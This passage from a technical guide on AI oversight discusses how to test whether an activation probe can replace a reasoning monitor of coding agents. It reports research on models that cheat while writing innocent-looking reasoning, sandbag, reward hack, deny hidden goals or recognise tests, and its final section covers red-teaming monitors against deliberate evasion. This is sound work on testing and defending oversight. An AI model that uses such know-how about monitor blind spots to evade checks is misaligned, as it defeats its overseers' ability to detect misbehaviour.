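These are also minimums, and a good probe can easily fail a test of the minimum size. A probe with a true loss rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of losing none of 59 catches. With 124 catches, the developer could allow two losses and still rule out a loss rate of 5%, and the same probe would pass 87% of the time. The developer has to choose the sample size and the number of allowed losses together in advance, because adding cases after a failure until the probe passes would invalidate the 95% figure.

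### Losses concentrated in one category

The 48 lost cases could be spread across every kind of misbehaviour or concentrated in one. Suppose that 30 of the 400 cases involve deceiving the user, and that 24 of the lost cases are among them:

| Category | Cases | Both catch | Only old catches | Only new catches | Neither catches | Retained coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving the user | 30 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 6 | 0% |
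| Everything else | 370 | 272 | 24 | 48 | 26 | 92% |
| **All cases** | 400 | 272 | 48 | 48 | 32 | 85% |

The probe catches no deception. In the other categories its detection rate is 86%, against 80% for the reasoning monitor, and this gain exactly offsets the missed deception in the totals. Even the overall retained coverage of 85% does not show that one kind of misbehaviour now goes undetected.

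A probe could plausibly fail in this way because it depends on its training examples. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that simple probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models at recognising high-stakes conversations, with an average AUROC above 0.91. It also warns of blind spots if developers overlook a concept when deciding what to train for. The imaginary developer in the earlier worksheet had only 12 real examples of deception.

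A total loss is easy to detect once the developer separates the categories. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all 24 going against the probe would be 0.5²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. It is much harder to show that the probe has lost nothing in a small category. If the probe had caught all 24 deception cases that the old monitor caught, the developer could say only that the true loss was below about 12%.

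Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had this difficulty even with a far larger study. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women to test replacing the second of two human readers with an AI system. Across 723 cancers, sensitivity (the detection rate) was 1.2 percentage points higher with the AI system, and the result easily passed a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin. But 25 of the 29 subgroups contained fewer than 300 cancers. For the 35 cancers imaged on Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 points lower with the AI system, with a confidence interval from 14.3 points lower to no difference.

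Some important categories may have no label. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that overall figures concealed performance differences of up to 20% on medically important groups of images. These groups tended to be rare, badly labelled or hard to recognise. The researchers looked for them by adding more detailed labels, reviewing the model's errors and using software to group similar images. A developer can do the same with lost cases, but should confirm any pattern on new cases, because a pattern found in only 48 transcripts may be due to chance.

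### Margins by severity and many categories

A loss of detection that is tolerable for mild misbehaviour may be unacceptable for sabotage. HPV testing already uses stricter thresholds for more severe disease. *Clinical Validation of Four Point‐of‐Care High‐Risk HPV Assays, Including Two Reduced‐Valency Assays* applies criteria to the ratio of the new test's detection rate to the old one's. The lower confidence limit of this ratio must be at least 90% for moderate or worse precancerous changes, and at least 95% for severe changes and cancer. In the 400-case example, the ratio is 100% with a lower confidence limit of about 94%, so the probe would meet the threshold for moderate cases but not the one for severe cases.

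A developer could likewise rule out a loss of 5% for medium-severity misbehaviour and 1% for the most severe. The 1% limit requires the most catches, 299, but severe cases are the rarest, so nearly all of those catches would have to come from staged scenarios, despite their weaknesses. A developer who cannot collect enough should keep the reasoning monitor for the most severe category instead of relaxing the limit.

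Testing many categories also produces false findings. If the probe is no worse in any of ten categories and the developer tests each at the 5% level, the chance of finding a loss somewhere is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection but detects more losses. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 5% divided by the number of tests, the second with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. With five categories and p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, Bonferroni finds a loss only in the first category, because its limit is 0.01 for every test. Holm's method also finds a loss in the second, where its limit is 0.0125.

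Both corrections reduce false findings of a loss by making real losses easier to miss, which is the wrong priority when deciding whether to remove a safeguard. The developer can instead require the probe to pass a non-inferiority test in every category. This needs no correction, because a probe with an unacceptable loss in one category has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test, however many others it passes. But good probes will often fail this requirement. A probe with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35% chance of passing them all. This is a reason to test a few broad categories with plenty of cases in each, and to use finer divisions only to look for problems.

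### Related runs of the same task

The calculations so far assume that the cases are independent. But developers often run an agent on the same task several times, and a monitor that misses one run is likely to miss the others. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one reading test about three times as large.

*ClawsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that do office work, measured a correlation of 0.48 between results from repeated runs of the same task. If the 400 cases came from 80 tasks with five runs each, and the differences between the monitors were just as strongly correlated, the variance would increase by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.48 = 2.92. The one-sided bound on the net loss would then rise from 4.0 points to 6.9, and the probe would fail the test it passed before.

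In practice the developer does not need to estimate the correlation. A method called the cluster bootstrap takes account of it by resampling whole tasks:

1. Draw 80 tasks at random from the 80, allowing repeats, and keep all five runs of each.
2. Recalculate the net loss and the retained coverage.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and use the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

The method fails when the probe has lost no cases, because every resample also contains none and the interval has zero width. The exact formula still works if the developer counts tasks instead of runs, as when setting a threshold. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) handles paired and related cases and corrects for multiple tests.

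### Choosing the margin before the test

The probe passed with a margin of 5 points and would have failed with a margin of 3. A developer who has already seen the results can therefore choose the verdict by choosing the margin. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards, because nobody can then show convincingly that the data did not influence it.

Reporting the smallest margin that the data would support does not solve this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which examines the replacement of AI judges with newer versions, reports such margins as limits on the size of the effect, not as proof of equivalence. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops methods for margins chosen after the fact, but a developer planning a replacement can choose one in advance.

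The choice of margin should start with the harm it would allow. In the running example, 100,000 transcripts contained 120 cases of misbehaviour, so a 5-point loss in the detection rate would mean six more missed cases per 100,000 transcripts. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agent can do in those six cases. Margins from other fields are little help. According to *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), a trial of antibiotics for children with pneumonia used 8 points and a trial of HIV drugs used 12, and each figure reflects what doctors considered tolerable for that illness.

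The margin should also be smaller than the old monitor's benefit. Suppose an action-only monitor would detect 70% of the 400 cases, 10 points fewer than the reasoning monitor, with a confidence interval for the difference of 6 to 14 points. With a margin of 7 points, the developer might approve a probe that is no better than the action-only monitor. The European Medicines Agency's method for drugs starts from the lower limit, here 6 points, and preserves a fixed part of it. Preserving 60% would leave a margin of 2.4 points. The agency adds that preserving such a fraction does not by itself make the loss acceptable, so the developer still has to consider the harm.

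Smaller margins require much larger tests. If the monitors are equally good and disagree on a share p of cases, the number of cases that gives an 80% chance of passing with margin Δ is

n = 6.18 × p/Δ²

With 24% disagreement, a 5-point margin needs about 590 cases and a 2-point margin about 3,700. A developer should not choose a margin just because the available cases can support it. The European Medicines Agency rejects this practice and says that researchers should instead acknowledge that they cannot demonstrate the result to the expected standard. It also does not accept a new treatment's other expected advantages as a reason for a wider margin. By the same reasoning, a developer should not accept a larger loss in the test because a probe costs little to run. The developer can consider the saving later, when weighing the measured loss against everything else.

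The developer should also set the mix of cases in advance, because easy cases make any two monitors look alike. If the developer added 400 blatant cases that both monitors catch, retained coverage would rise from 85% to 93% and the bound on the net loss would fall from 4.0 points to 2.0, even though the probe would still lose the same 48 cases. The added cases would not affect McNemar's test, and Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out examples on which two models are unlikely to disagree, to save money. For the other measures, the developer should either match the proportion of easy cases to live use or report the easy cases separately.

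### Losses that add up over several replacements

Small losses can accumulate over successive replacements even if each replacement passes a non-inferiority test. With a 5-point margin and enough cases, five replacements that each lost 4 points could all pass, and the detection rate would fall from 80% to 60%. A monitor can go through that many versions within months. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a safety filter that the company Sangfor put into use in March 2026, and six successive versions trained on threats that got past it between April and June.

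Statisticians who study drug trials call this gradual decline bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for medical software, with a 5-point margin for both the detection rate and the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. When the approval policy compared each version only with the last approved one, both measures declined steadily.

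Comparing every version with the original prevents a long decline below the original's performance, but it allows later improvements to be lost. In a simulation where versions got better and then alternately worse and better, this policy did about as badly as approving every version. Feng and colleagues controlled the decline by requiring each version to be non-inferior to every previously approved version, including the best one so far.

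HPV testing uses fixed reference points for the same purpose. *Quality assurance in human papillomavirus testing for primary cervical screening* explains that international guidelines compare new tests with two specific older ones that performed well in long-term screening trials, rather than with whichever test a laboratory used last. The developer can use the fixed record of the original reasoning monitor's catches as its reference point. The team that builds the probes should not have access to the cases in that record, or later versions of the probes may do well on them without getting better at detecting misbehaviour.

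## Testing the activation monitor on behaviour it was not trained on

In the 400-case example, the probe caught none of the 30 deception cases, and the developer found out because the test set had a category for deception. Misbehaviour that nobody has anticipated has no category and no training examples. A reasoning monitor can still recognise it from the text, but a probe will catch it only if the activations resemble those from the kinds of misbehaviour it was trained on. To estimate how often that happens, the developer can leave a well-understood behaviour out of a probe's training data and test whether the probe catches it.

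### Holding out whole behaviours

The developer removes every example of one behaviour from the training data, trains the probe on the rest and tests it on the removed behaviour, then repeats this for each of the other behaviours. A random split would put examples of the same behaviour, such as cheating on tests, in both the training and test halves, so it would measure only how well the probe recognises behaviours it was trained on.

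If the reasoning monitor's instructions list cheating on tests, it has help that it wouldn't have with an unforeseen behaviour. To make the comparison with the activation monitor fair, the developer should run the reasoning monitor again with general instructions that don't mention cheating, such as "flag anything the user would object to".

Suppose that 200 of the 370 cases without deception involve cheating on tests and 170 involve exceeding permissions. The developer trains one extra probe without any cheating and another without any permission violations, and sets every threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. The detection rates, again invented, are:

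| Behaviour tested | Reasoning monitor, behaviour named | Reasoning monitor, not named | Probe trained on it | Probe not trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tests | 81% | 75% | 88% | 60% |
| Exceeding permissions | 79% | 70% | 85% | 40% |

For cheating, the probe is 7 points ahead on behaviour the developer prepared for and 15 points behind on behaviour the developer didn't. For permissions, it is 6 points ahead and 30 points behind. Which monitor catches more in total depends on how much future misbehaviour is of a new kind. The probe catches more until new kinds make up about 32% of cases, going by the cheating figures, or about 17%, going by the permissions figures. Nobody knows the true share, but a developer who expects new models to misbehave in new ways should not assume it is small.

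Behaviours overlap, which can spoil the test. An agent that edits a test file it isn't allowed to change is both cheating and exceeding its permissions, so the developer has to remove that case from the training data of both extra probes. The developer must also not use the held-out cases to choose the layer, the pooling method or the threshold. A developer who tries ten layers and keeps the one that does best on the held-out behaviour has in effect trained on it. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, for example, tested on six outside datasets but used separate samples from four of them during development, so only the other two were entirely new.

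The held-out behaviour should also differ substantially from the training behaviour. If the monitor is trained on agents that edit failing tests, testing it on agents that delete them is too easy. Holding out broad groups of behaviour is better, even though this leaves fewer groups.

Having few behaviours limits the conclusion more than having few cases does. If a probe does well on all ten held-out behaviours, and those ten were a random sample of everything an agent might do, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that the probe fails on fewer than about 26% of behaviours, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Lowering that bound to 5% would require the probe to do well on all of 59 behaviours. The held-out behaviours are also not a random sample, because somebody has already noticed them. The test therefore gives much better evidence when a probe fails to generalise than when it succeeds.

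### Changing the setting

A probe can also miss familiar misbehaviour in an unfamiliar setting. The developer can hold out settings in the same way as behaviours:

| What to hold out | Training data for the coding agent | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Web applications | Database administration |
| Format | Tool results in JSON, a structured data format | The same results as plain text |
| Language | Instructions and comments in English | The same tasks in Japanese |
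| Context length | Transcripts under 8,000 tokens | Transcripts over 100,000 tokens |

Each test needs harmless cases from the new setting as well as misbehaviour. Suppose the probe catches 85% of misbehaviour in English with a false-alarm rate of 1%. With the same threshold, it catches 88% in Japanese but also flags 9% of harmless Japanese transcripts, a problem the developer would miss by testing only on misbehaviour. When the developer raises the threshold to bring false alarms back to 1%, the probe catches only 52% of the Japanese misbehaviour.

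The results at the unchanged threshold show what would happen if Japanese traffic arrived without warning, and those at the reset threshold show whether the probe can still separate misbehaviour from harmless work. Detection was 52% after the reset, so the probe needs Japanese training examples. A separate threshold for Japanese would have been enough if the reset had restored detection to 85%.

To test context length, the developer can have the agent do more harmless work before and after the same misbehaviour, so that a difference in length isn't confused with a difference in the kind of task. Google DeepMind's experience suggests that length should be tested separately. Hollinsworth and colleagues list work by Kramár and colleagues (2026) among the efforts to redesign probes so that they keep working on long inputs.

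A developer who picks a pooling method by testing it on one behaviour should also expect it to be wrong for some others. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found that averaging over all tokens worked nearly as well as the best method, while using only the last token consistently did badly. This makes sense because high stakes are usually a property of a whole conversation. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, by Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, used probes on reasoning text to predict what a model would go on to do. There, averaging and using the last token both gave results close to guessing, while taking the highest score reached an AUROC of up to 0.95.

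If a probe fails in a new setting, training it on a few labelled examples from that setting may recover much of its performance. The high-stakes probes improved noticeably after the researchers added 32 such examples. With more, the probes outperformed the best language model that worked from instructions alone. Keeping the original synthetic examples in the training data still helped when there were 256 new ones. But this method works only after somebody has noticed the failure and labelled some cases, so it doesn't help with behaviour that is still unknown.

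### How far published probes generalise

The high-stakes study is one of the cleaner tests of a change in setting. The researchers trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o, then tested them on data that included medical notes, mental health conversations and requests involving tools. They also removed training examples that a simple word-counting classifier found too easy, so that the probes could not rely on words such as "trivial". On the new data, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language model. The probe's average AUROC on the development data was more than 0.95, which had made it look much closer to adequate. The researchers concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

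The target in that study was always the same, so it provides little evidence about new behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on false statements and tested them on sabotage. Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Most are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a true or false reply. The test cases were coding agents that had received secret instructions to pursue a second task.

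The probes scored sabotage indirectly, through the agent's answers to a follow-up question. After each command, the researchers added "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" to the transcript. They ran each probe once with the agent answering "Yes" and once with it answering "No", and used the difference between the two scores. If the agent had sabotaged something, "No" was a lie, and the probes had learned to detect lies.

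At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a strong language model that was given only the agent's actions. This is a large gain on a kind of misbehaviour missing from most of the training data, and detection was still improving when the researchers ran out of training examples. Because the language model was not given the agent's reasoning, the result does not show how the probe compares with a monitor that reads it. The researchers also set each threshold using the test cases, so detection rates would probably be somewhat lower in real use.

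Adding a question is a promising way to make a probe less dependent on its examples, since a developer can write a new question in a minute. But it doesn't make the probe fully open-ended. On BashArena, a set of longer tasks, the general question produced too many false alarms, so the researchers switched to "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" That question works if the developer already suspects a hidden side task. Developers who use this method should hold out behaviours when choosing the question as well as when training the probe.

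Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) also reports that a narrow training set was enough. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without doing what it was meant to require. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, found an activation pattern by comparing averages over simple synthetic code examples. It says that probes built on this work generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that reasoning monitors miss. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of the runs it examined, across three open models and three benchmarks. At 96%, only one run in 25 is harmless, so a developer repeating the study would need harmless runs from elsewhere to measure a low false-alarm rate.

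### Tasks where reading the reasoning fails

A probe might be worth using if it catches things that reasoning monitors miss. In 2026 Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks chosen because a language model reading the reasoning text did badly on them. Most involve predicting what a model will do next, detecting whether something influenced it, or judging how typical an answer is. The researchers compared versions of GPT-5.2, with and without labelled examples, against three kinds of probe and a classifier that used only word counts from the reasoning text.

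Probes or the word-frequency classifier beat the language models on six of the nine tasks. The researchers fixed every threshold before testing on unfamiliar data. In one task, the monitor had to predict whether a model was about to stop reasoning and answer. Because the same opening can lead to different continuations, the researchers ran the model 50 times from each point and kept only the points where at least 45 runs agreed. They also balanced the stopping and continuing examples by length, since long reasoning is more likely to be near its end.

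On that task, probes trained on a mixture of subjects had AUROCs above 0.90 on maths problems, which were not in their training data. The language models did worse than guessing. They predicted that nearly every model would stop soon, and one version answered yes every time. Some of the classifiers did better when trained on the mixture than on maths problems alone, which is a good reason to choose varied examples when only a limited number can be labelled.

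At least part of the probes' advantage came from having labelled examples for the task rather than from access to activations, since the word-frequency classifier had no such access and was among the better methods. On unfamiliar data, language models did better than the probes at predicting a model's reply to a follow-up question. On another task, recognising an untypical answer, nearly every method was close to chance. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, the conference paper on the same tasks, concludes that no method dominates, that good results on familiar data often reflect shortcuts in the dataset, and that human reviewers frequently did no better than chance.

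These tasks are also mostly stand-ins for misbehaviour. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) comes closer to the replacement problem. It studies models that learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat, in training that rewarded them for finishing the task and for satisfying a reasoning monitor. One setting used ordinary programming problems that the model could have solved honestly, and the other used a task in which cheating was the only way to get the reward. After the models learned to fool the reasoning monitor, linear probes on the activations at the reasoning tokens still caught a high share of the cheating.

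That is encouraging evidence that the two monitors can fail separately. But it covers only one behaviour, cheating on programming tasks, and the models had learned to satisfy a text monitor, not a probe. It therefore doesn't show how the probe would perform against deliberate attempts to fool it. A developer also needs to know the false-alarm rate before comparing a high detection rate with the other results here.

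### Whether a probe detects the topic or the model's own state

A probe could do well on all of these tests by recognising text about misbehaviour. Such a probe would be a low-compute text classifier, and it would fail when the text shows no sign of the model's misbehaviour, which is when developers most want to use activations.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a monitor's success depends on activations from when the model acted. In their main task, a user described a personal dispute, asked who was in the wrong and hinted at the preferred answer. The monitor had to predict whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The researchers switched off the model's reasoning, so the monitor had no written explanation to use.

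Their monitors were more powerful than linear probes. Each was a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, which let the model answer a yes-or-no question about the conversation it had just processed. The adapter switched on only after the conversation ended, so it couldn't alter the model's answer. The researchers trained separate monitors on the original activations and on activations from three altered versions of the same conversation. All of them had to predict what happened in the original. The AUROCs cover four models:

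| Information the monitor used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations from the original conversation | 0.96–0.98 |
| Same conversation, with a note saying it was a replay | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same words, pasted into a single user message | 0.95–0.97 |
| A paraphrase of the conversation | 0.87–0.91 |
| The model's relative confidence in its two possible answers | 0.92–0.96 |
| The model's own opinion, without extra training | 0.64–0.80 |

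The original activations scored highest every time, but never by more than 0.014 above the best altered version. Most of the information the monitors needed was still available when the model processed the same words as a record of somebody else's conversation. One would expect this if the monitors depended mainly on the content of the text and on how this particular model tends to respond to it.

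The advantage of the monitors with the original activations was often larger in the difficult cases, where paraphrasing the question changed the answer that the model would have given without a hint, and so changed whether the hint had made a difference. Every method did worse on these cases. The confidence measure, which had seemed almost as good as a monitor, lost up to 0.275 of its AUROC, while the monitors with the original activations stayed ahead of the others on average for all four models. The original activations therefore seem to carry something extra, which Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to identify, although a test set full of easy cases would hide it.

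This partly eases the earlier worry about running a probe on recorded transcripts, because a monitor may lose very little when a model processes its own past conversation in a slightly different form. But the altered conversations always contained the same model's answers, each a single token. The study does not show that the loss would be as small for a long transcript written by a different version of the agent.

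A simpler check is to run the probe on harmless transcripts about misbehaviour. In these, the coding agent might review a log in which another agent cheated, write a training course on password theft, or refuse a user's request to delete a failing test. If the probe flags 1% of ordinary work but 30% of these transcripts, it is responding largely to the topic. The developer should report the rate for these transcripts separately, because they are probably too rare in live traffic to affect the overall false-alarm rate.

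The opposite check compares statements that read alike but differ in whether they are true. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this on eight models that each had a hidden goal and denied it when asked. Besides the pair described earlier, they compared each model's false denials with its honest denials of goals it did not have. The probes' AUROCs were above 0.90 for five of the eight models. A much simpler measure, how readily the model would have admitted the goal instead of denying it, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe. A developer should include this measure in the comparison, since it needs no training examples.

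In that experiment, the researchers trained one model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and to deny doing so. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. With free users, for whom the model behaved normally, it caught only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. Another model had learned to do badly at maths on purpose, and the probe barely detected its denials (AUROC 0.63). When the researchers put an example of the behaviour in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

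A probe for lies may miss a dangerous tendency when the model is in a situation that doesn't trigger it. The developer should repeat the tests with different roles, users and system prompts, and should not treat a low score in one setting as evidence about the others.

### Running the probe without the reasoning text

Developers often train and test probes on transcripts full of reasoning text. A probe that relies on that text will become less reliable along with the monitor it replaced.

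Pooling can cause this. Suppose that when an agent misbehaves, its reasoning tokens score 1 on average and its command tokens score 0.2. If 90% of the tokens are reasoning, the average for the transcript is 0.92, well above a threshold of 0.5. If the next version of the agent misbehaves in the same way but writes only the commands, the average is 0.2 and the probe raises no alarm.

The developer can test for this in four ways:

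| Test | What the developer does | What a fall in detection would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Commands only | Pools the scores of command tokens and ignores those of reasoning tokens | The probe needs the activations at the reasoning tokens |
| Reasoning deleted | Removes the reasoning from a recorded transcript and computes the activations again | The probe needs the reasoning somewhere in the transcript |
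| Reasoning shortened | Runs the tasks again with a limit on how much the agent writes | The probe gets worse as the text shrinks |
| Reasoning off | Runs the tasks again with no written reasoning | The probe may not work on a model that reasons silently |

The commands-only test is easy but not sufficient, because the activations at a command still depend on the reasoning before it. Deleting the reasoning removes that influence, but it creates an odd transcript in which the agent acts without any lead-up and issues commands it might never have produced that way. New runs in which the agent can't reason first avoid this problem, but the agent may then misbehave more clumsily or not at all.

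Suppose the agent misbehaves on 100 tasks with reasoning on, and on 60 of the same tasks with reasoning off. On those 60, the probe catches 51 cases (85%) with reasoning and 33 (55%) without. The comparison has to be limited to these 60 tasks, because otherwise a different mix of cases could explain the drop. Suppose also that the developer's existing action-only monitor catches 36 of the 60 runs without reasoning. The probe then catches fewer cases than the action-only monitor, so it helps only if its 33 include some that the action-only monitor missed.

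As with a new language, the developer should evaluate the runs at both the old threshold and one reset on harmless runs that also lack reasoning. If resetting the threshold doesn't help, training the monitor on transcripts without reasoning may. Oldfield and colleagues' monitors had high AUROCs with reasoning switched off, but they were also trained with it off.

Published results give some reason to hope that probes can work without written reasoning. Only 5.5% of the transcripts in FIBS contain reasoning. In the sabotage tests, the software deleted earlier reasoning before the probe's question for two of the three model families, and the probes still did well. However, the agents had reasoned in writing before choosing each command, so the reasoning still shaped the commands. In a different test, where a hint pushed a model to change its answer, keeping the reasoning in the transcript improved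 every probe on the two model families where researchers tried this.

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports that cheating caused the activations at the reasoning tokens to diverge from those at the answer tokens. A probe trained to recognise cheating at the reasoning tokens might therefore miss it at the answer tokens. The reasoning in that study was misleading but still present, so the probes always had reasoning tokens to use.

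How much the activations reveal beyond the written reasoning may depend on the difficulty of the task. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* trained probes to predict a model's final answer to multiple-choice questions while it was still reasoning. On easier questions that mostly required recall, the probes could often identify the answer from the start, well before a language model reading the text could. On harder science questions, the probes and the text reader both began with low accuracy and improved together. The models answering these questions seem to have needed the written steps to reach an answer, so the probes had no finished answer to find earlier.

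If misbehaviour works in the same way, a probe will do best on plans that the model can form without writing, which are also the plans a reasoning monitor will miss. The two would then complement each other, but the study measured answers to exam questions, not plans to cheat. Its probes also had to combine information from many tokens, since linear probes on a single token were at most 32% accurate, against 25% for guessing. A developer who hopes that a very simple probe will detect silent reasoning should test it early, ideally before collecting thousands of labelled cases.

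### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools describe activations in words, which could restore the open-ended reading that a probe lacks. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents one that uses two extra copies of the monitored model. One copy turns an activation vector into a short passage of text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that passage alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild the activations must contain much of what was in them.

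Anthropic tested the tool on a model it had trained to have a secret motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated investigator using the tool identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the training data that produced it. Without the tool, the investigator succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability methods. This is an improvement at finding something nobody has described in advance, though at least 85% of attempts with the tool still failed.

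The tool has also found signs that models recognise tests even when they don't write that they do. These signs appeared in 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to use their data. A developer could use the same method to check whether models recognise staged scenarios as tests.

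The descriptions can be false. Anthropic found that they sometimes mention details that appear nowhere in the transcript. Readers can easily check such details against the transcript, but they can't easily check a statement about the model's intentions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being understandable or faithful, though they found that the descriptions became more informative anyway.

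*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that the reward can fail badly to ensure that the tool's statements are true. Before the main training, the tool learns from a language model's guesses about what the monitored model might be thinking. The researchers replaced these guesses with entirely implausible ones. The resulting tool rebuilt activations nearly as accurately as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The two copies can evidently develop a private code that looks like English, so a good reconstruction score is no evidence that a particular sentence is true. Anthropic's own staff look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

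Another obstacle is the amount of text the tool generates, which is hundreds of tokens for every activation vector it describes. At 300 tokens per description, describing every token of a 50,000-token transcript would take 15 million tokens. A developer could use a probe to choose which moments to describe, but the tool would then mostly explain behaviour the probe already detects. To find anything new, the developer would also have to run the tool on some randomly chosen moments.

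Other ways to depend less on labelled examples take less work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) built detectors from individual neurons, the small units within a model's layers. A language model or a similarity search chose the neurons, partly using automated descriptions of what makes them active. These detectors generally found harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Somebody still has to think of a new behaviour before a developer can build a detector for it, but the developer could then build one from a written description the same day.

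Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months, partly because monitorability is declining. Lindsey says this decline makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that examine activations directly. Anthropic had already used its translation tool to audit two models before their release, but in May 2026 it considered the tool impractical for large-scale monitoring while a model is training. Because Anthropic develops these tools and would benefit from their success, other developers have good reason to take this limit seriously.

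A developer can test such a tool as a monitor in much the same way as the others. A language model reads the descriptions and gives each transcript a suspicion score, following general instructions that don't name the held-out behaviour. The developer sets the threshold on harmless transcripts and measures detection on the same cases as before. The same model should also score the transcripts without the descriptions, and again with descriptions from unrelated transcripts. If detection is no better with the right descriptions than without any, the tool is only restating the text. If the wrong descriptions work equally well, the model is probably responding to their suspicious tone.

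## Testing both monitors against deliberate evasion

All the tests so far used a fixed set of cases. But someone trying to get past a monitor changes approach after each failure, so a monitor that does well on recorded cases may do badly in use. In a red-team evaluation, people or programs deliberately try to get misbehaviour past the monitor.

### Why a fixed test set overstates protection

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of 1,000 recorded attempts. If the ten misses were bad luck, an attacker who repeats one of them will probably get caught. But if the ten have something in common, an attacker who discovers it can get through every time. An attacker also needs only one approach that works, and the test set contains only approaches that somebody has already tried.

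Retries help an attacker even when the monitor's misses are random. If a monitor has a detection rate of 80%, at least one of ten independent attempts will get through 89% of the time. If the first alarm shuts down the agent or closes the attacker's account, the chance drops to 20%, because the first attempt has to get through. The developer should therefore count how many alarms testers set off before they evade the monitor.

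Anthropic has used both recorded and adaptive attacks to test classifiers meant to stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning text. According to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), upgrades to the classifiers cut the share of recorded attacks that got through from 31.5% to 0.4%, a factor of about 80. But an automated attacker that adapted to the classifiers needed only three to three and a half times as many requests as before. A developer who tested only with recorded attacks would have thought the problem almost solved. In live traffic, the success rate of extraction attempts fell from 33.8% to zero on one model, but only from 18.6% to 8.1% on another. Anthropic made other improvements in the same period, so the classifiers may not account for all of the fall in live traffic.

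### Giving testers the same chance against each monitor

To compare two monitors, the developer must have testers try to evade both under the same conditions. The testers could try to make the imaginary coding agent complete a forbidden side task, such as reading a file outside its permissions, without setting off an alarm.

| What to keep equal | Rule for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Testers get a one-page description of each monitor and what it looks for |
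| Access | After each attempt, testers learn whether the monitor raised an alarm, but not its score |
| Time | Each team has 40 hours against each monitor |
| Success criterion | The agent completes both the side task and its ordinary task, and the monitor raises no alarm |

Both monitors' thresholds should be set before the test to give the same false-alarm rate. Half the teams should start with the old monitor and half with the new one, because what they learn about the agent in the first round will help them in the second. Access is the hardest condition to equalise, because full access to a reasoning monitor means having its instructions, while full access to a probe means having its weights and the agent's activations. One solution is to run the test twice, once with the access an outsider would have and once with full access.

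The definition of success can change the result substantially. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, outside experts reported success in 11 of the 22 combinations of task and model they tried. 智东西 reports that in nine of those 11, Anthropic found that the experts had used a second model with weaker safeguards or none, although the rules required the protected model to carry out every step. Applying that rule reduces the number of successes from 11 to 2. Anthropic has also pointed out that developers have no agreed way to describe how severe a successful attack is, so each has to write its own definition.

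Testers should also attempt the tasks with no monitor running, to separate the difficulty the monitor adds from the difficulty of the tasks themselves. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, most tasks took the automated attacker 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The safeguards raised the cost of an attack by up to 28 times.

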